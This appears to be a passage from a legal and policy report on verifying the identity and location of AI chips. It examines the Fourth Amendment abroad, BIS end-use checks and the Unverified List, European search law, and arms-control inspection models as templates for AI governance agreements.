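Technical limits make it possible to judge whether a check has grown beyond identity and location, though they do not settle every legal question. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location checks as separate from reports on AI workloads, checks on how chips are connected, and licences that a chip needs to run. It warns that careless design could increase government surveillance and expose trade secrets.

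A proposed check has become a search of computing activity if any of these is true:

- **It depends on the work.** The report would differ depending on whether the chip was training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. Power use and activity levels fail this test, while an occasional slow reply from a busy server does not.
- **It reaches content.** The software or the inspector can read programs, model weights, training data or customers' files, even if the rules say not to look.
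- **It needs a customer's key.** Somebody has to decrypt customer data or weaken its encryption to complete the check.
- **It identifies the work's owner.** The report names the customers renting the chips or links them to particular jobs.

A check that avoids all four can still be unfair or unsafe, so the rule that creates it should also require the following:

- The software reports a result and cannot slow, disable or reprogram the chip.
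- Timings from passed checks expire on a published date, and officials need separate legal authority to use them for anything else.
- The owner can see the result, get a second measurement from another landmark, and have a neutral person review a disputed failure before any penalty.
- Nobody can add a new kind of data without a public rule change and a fresh outside review.

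## Checks on foreign soil and under treaties

Congress can authorize a BIS inspector to enter a server hall in Ohio, though the owner can invoke the Fourth Amendment against her. If the server hall is in Johor, Malaysia, only the Malaysian government can let her in, and a Malaysian owner probably has no Fourth Amendment rights. Export controls mostly concern chips abroad, so the host government's permission usually matters more than a warrant.

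### What the Fourth Amendment covers abroad

In 1986 American drug agents searched the Mexican homes of Rene Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen under arrest in California. The head of Mexico's federal judicial police had authorised the searches, but the agents had no American warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not apply when US agents search a nonresident foreigner's property in another country.

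The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", which the majority took to mean those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection with it. Verdugo-Urquidez was in the United States only because officers had brought him there. The majority added that an American warrant would have no force in Mexico.

Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote but put no weight on the words "the people". He relied on practical obstacles, such as the lack of local judges who could issue an American warrant, the possibility that ideas of privacy differ abroad, and the need to work with foreign officials.

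A Malaysian cloud company might argue that buying American chips under a US licence gives it the voluntary connection to the United States that Verdugo-Urquidez lacked. According to a case summary published by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, the Court left the meaning of such a connection unclear. But the company would very probably lose, because a purchase from California does not remove any of the obstacles Kennedy saw to requiring a warrant abroad. In a 2020 free-speech case, the Court also stated that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

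An American company with a data centre in Johor has more protection than a Malaysian one. Kennedy stressed that the 1990 case did not concern a citizen's rights. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that agents who search an American's property abroad need no warrant but must act reasonably. If a separate Malaysian subsidiary owns the chips, however, the subsidiary may have no more protection than a Malaysian-owned company under the 2020 ruling.

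Remote checks raise the question of where the search happens. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court reasoned that any Fourth Amendment violation occurred entirely in Mexico, where agents searched the defendant's houses, even though he was tried in California. By the same reasoning, any violation caused by sending a message from Virginia to a chip in Johor, Malaysia, would occur in Johor. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a chip.

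### Permission from the host state

American officers do not gain a right to enter a foreign site just because the Constitution does not restrict the search. Under international law, a state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. The drug agents therefore telephoned Mexican officials before the searches, and BIS went to Megaspeed with the Singaporean police.

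If the owner refuses an inspection, what happens next depends on the host country's law. A BIS officer in Singapore has to leave when asked, but local police may be able to get a warrant from a local court. A joint visit can therefore go further than a visit by American officials alone, but only if the host government thinks its own law may have been broken or has agreed to help enforce American law.

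It is less clear whether a remote check needs the host country's consent. Timed messages cross borders constantly, and a landmark server in Singapore can time replies from a chip in Johor without anyone entering Malaysia. But Malaysia could forbid companies on its territory to answer, so a lasting programme would need Malaysia to at least tolerate it.

### How BIS arranges an end-use check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how checks after shipment work:

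1. Specialists study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments or buyers.
2. They notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in their intended use.
3. The specialists recommend a rating. "Favorable" closes the case, "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check.
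4. After either of the two bad ratings, BIS should put the party on an internal watch list, refer the case to its investigators, or both.

The "unverified" rating matters most for chips because BIS can act on it even when an officer has found only a locked warehouse and no violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 after shipment. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. Only 11 such officers were in place in 2025, according to a bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, and dozens of countries had none assigned. Each officer therefore averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, for goods of every kind. Agents who travel from the United States do other checks, on what the bureau's *Sentinel Program* (2015) calls Sentinel trips.

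The audit found serious gaps in the follow-up. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of more than 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, or about one in 14,600, though the share for AI chips may have been higher. Of the 642 files, 99 were still open months or years later, including 23 in which nobody had made the check. In 13 other files, BIS had not put Chinese parties with bad results on its watch list.

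BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because their computer system cannot send reminders. BIS agreed to monitor its files more closely, but until it does, a forgotten file could help a smuggler as much as a foreign government's refusal to allow a check.

### When a government blocks a check

A government can weaken these visits considerably, without refusing them, by limiting their length. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reports that Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US official, said China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained them and sometimes allowed only half a day. At five minutes a chip, one officer could examine about 48 chips in four hours. If 5 per cent of the chips at a large site were missing, the officer would have a 91 per cent chance of noticing, but if 1 per cent were missing, the chance would be only 38 per cent.

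In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for checks on foreign companies. If a check did not take place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS would begin adding the company to the Unverified List, according to an analysis on JD Supra. If the host government still prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 parties, all in China, to the Unverified List the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

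Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) amended regulation, *§ 744.11 License requirements*, a company may be considered a risk because of circumstances outside its control, such as a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government. An honest company can therefore lose access to American goods because its ministry will not schedule a visit. This is harsh, but it gives the company a strong reason to press the ministry, which BIS cannot do nearly as well.

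There is some evidence that the pressure worked. In December 2022 the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, described a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). According to the inspector general, checks in China and Hong Kong also rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 in the next, which began six days before the new policy. But China lifted its strict Covid restrictions that winter, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to the pressure.

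The threat of being listed by BIS works only on a company that wants more American goods under its own name. A shell company that has already resold its chips loses little when BIS lists it. In that case, a blocked check is more useful as a warning to the next exporter than as a threat to the company.

### China's response to location checks

In the summer of 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chips. TRT World reports that the regulator asked whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems, and that Nvidia firmly denied they could. In December, President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China, but analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it amid the heightened scrutiny. Those doubts were about purchases and leave open whether China would let a licensed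 chip respond to a location check.

The Chinese concern has some basis. Members of Congress had proposed studying ways to alter smuggled chips, and an American company could update the software used in a Chinese data centre. Even if the program only signed challenges, China would need to examine the code and the firmware to confirm that it did nothing else.

China can also rely on its Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A signed reply sent to BIS might count as such data. A US licence could then require a Chinese buyer to send replies that a Chinese order forbade.

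This conflict would do little to hinder the search for smuggled chips. A check on a chip in Johor does not need China's cooperation, and nobody expects a smuggled chip in Shenzhen to respond. The conflict would instead hinder checks on chips that BIS had licensed for China. But a response from one of these chips would show only that it was still in the country, not that its licensed buyer still had it, so BIS would need visits in any case.

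### How German law separates inspection from search

BIS also conducts checks in countries with strong privacy laws. In April 2025 it added 18 parties to the Unverified List, including six in Finland, one in Italy and one in Britain, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List*. Local officials who help with these visits must follow their own country's rules on entering a company's premises.

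Germany draws the line between inspection and search more clearly than the United States does. Its constitution protects the home and generally requires a judge's order for a search. In October 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a law that let chambers of crafts inspect workshops. It held that the protection of the home covers business premises too, but that officials may enter and inspect them without a judge's order if:

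- a specific statute authorises the entry
- the entry serves a permitted purpose and is necessary for it
- the statute makes clear the purpose, the subject and the extent of the inspection
- officials come at times when the premises are normally in business use

German courts later described a search as a deliberate hunt for people, things or facts that the occupier would not disclose voluntarily. Under that description, whether an inspection counts as a search depends on the officials' purpose, whereas in the American stereo case it depended on whether the officer had moved the equipment.

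Suppose a German statute required owners to register AI chips and show them on request. An inspector who opened a server to read a registered chip's number would probably be inspecting rather than searching, because the owner had declared the chip and had to show it. If she opened cupboards to look for undeclared chips, she would probably be searching and would need a judge's order. In the United States, both acts would be searches unless the owner consented. The German approach fits a chip register well, but it would require a judge's order for the part of the visit most likely to find hidden chips.

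### Company premises in European human-rights law

The European Court of Human Rights hears cases against 46 countries under the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 8 of the Convention protects the home and private life. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), a case about a search of a lawyer's office, the Court held that this protection can extend to business premises, but that governments may have more freedom to intrude there than in a private home.

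In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights applied the protection of the home to companies' offices. French officials investigating illegal agreements between road builders had entered the offices of 56 companies and taken several thousand documents without a judge's permission. The Court found a violation because the officials had very wide powers with too few safeguards.

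A warrant is not always necessary, however. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), which concerned an inspection by a competition authority, the Court accepted that a thorough review by a judge afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant. The company won because it had not received such a review. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), the Court again found a violation, because Italian law gave tax inspectors too much discretion over when to enter business premises and what to examine.

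The facts of *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) are closer to those of a data centre inspection. Norwegian tax officials ordered three companies that shared a server to hand over a copy of all its data, including material unrelated to tax. The Court found no violation, partly because the companies had advance notice, could attend when officials opened the copy, and could challenge the order.

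If European judges accept copying a whole server under such safeguards, they would probably accept reading its serial number under similar ones. A law for chip checks in Finland or Italy should therefore specify what inspectors may examine and give the owner prompt access to a judge. It would not necessarily have to require a warrant for each visit.

### How arms-control inspections work

Diplomacy can secure a single visit, but regular access between rivals usually takes a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for two kinds of inspection. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, with two to five days' notice at most commercial sites. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in a country they suspect of violating the treaty.

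Nuclear inspections have a similar structure. The IAEA routinely checks declared nuclear material under a basic agreement with each country. The Additional Protocol, which many countries have also signed, lets inspectors visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The IAEA may not use these visits to check every declaration mechanically, so they are more like triggered inspections than routine audits.

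Both treaties protect secrets through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see if it still helps them answer their question. In a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing every room.

These techniques would suit checks of identity and location, because an inspector can read a label or receive a signed reply while every screen in the room is covered. They would not suit checking what the chips are computing, since the covered screens might show that information.

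Inspectors may find chemical traces in a plant that has made nerve agent even after its owner cleans it, but if a server has been taken away by lorry, they will find only an empty rack. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to a challenged site. That would be far too long for chips unless somebody watched the exits throughout.

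A chip treaty would also produce more paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* counts 257 changes and new activities in that year's American declaration to the IAEA. Replacements alone would cause more changes than that every month in a register of one million chips, even at the low rate found at the Illinois research centre.

The same report shows how concerns about secrecy can prevent agreement. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001. In BIS's account, the draft agreement would not have increased confidence that countries were complying, and would have put national security and confidential business information at risk. Chip owners could object to broad inspections on the same grounds, which is a practical reason to start by checking labels and locations.

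### When an American owner refuses international inspectors

The United States has already had to reconcile such treaties with the Fourth Amendment. Under its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials must first ask for the owner's consent, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection.

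The 2006 law on the Additional Protocol also lets owners refuse inspection, but it provides only for administrative warrants, even when the IAEA is following up a suspicion. The United States can keep the IAEA out of activities with direct national security significance.

| | Routine access | Access on suspicion | If an American owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared plants | Challenge inspection at any site | Administrative warrant for a routine visit, criminal warrant for a challenge |
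| IAEA safeguards and Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear material | Extra visits to resolve questions | Administrative warrant |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Continuing access to monitored chips | Challenge inspection within 24 hours | Congress would have to decide |

The nuclear model seems better for most chip checks. If 40 registered chips stop replying, officials have a reason to look but probably not enough evidence for a criminal warrant. The chemical model seems better for searching an undeclared building, where inspectors might disturb people who own no AI chips.

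A treaty that required chip owners to admit inspectors would still be subject to the Constitution's limits on searches. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices reasoned that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution, and courts have since treated that as the rule.

### What proposed AI agreements leave to domestic law

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require more access than either arms-control treaty does. Intelligence services and domestic law-enforcement agencies would work together to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to clusters above the limit of 16 H100s to check whether each site was training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant functions on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive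 information.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes what a state can learn alone, for example from satellite images, from what it can learn only if the other state cooperates. Cooperation exposes secrets, and they expect this to be the central political obstacle to some agreements. To reduce that risk, they propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check compliance without revealing the underlying data.

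The Oxford report estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after about five years of serious work. A check limited to identity and location needs much less new equipment, since chips can already sign a challenge. The report also advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would help human inspectors too, because they could reach the chips without passing places such as weapons laboratories.

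Harack and colleagues call the state that demonstrates its compliance the "Prover". In the United States, private companies own most of the chips, so the government could prove very little unless US law gave it access to them. Congress could require a licence for declared clusters and make continuing access a condition of it. A single administrative warrant would be a poor substitute, since judges normally approve a visit rather than a permanent presence.

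Undeclared clusters are harder to inspect legally. Suppose China reports a hidden cluster in Texas, and the treaty's council approves a challenge inspection. An American judge could consider a warrant application within the 24 hours allowed, but she would want to know why anyone believed the chips were there. If the only evidence came from a Chinese spy whom China would not identify, she might well refuse the warrant, and the United States would have to violate either the treaty or its Constitution.

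The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem. It lets a country take account of its constitutional duties on searches when granting access, but a country that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. For the building in Texas, the United States could offer electricity records and let inspectors watch the exits while its own agents looked for evidence that a judge would accept.
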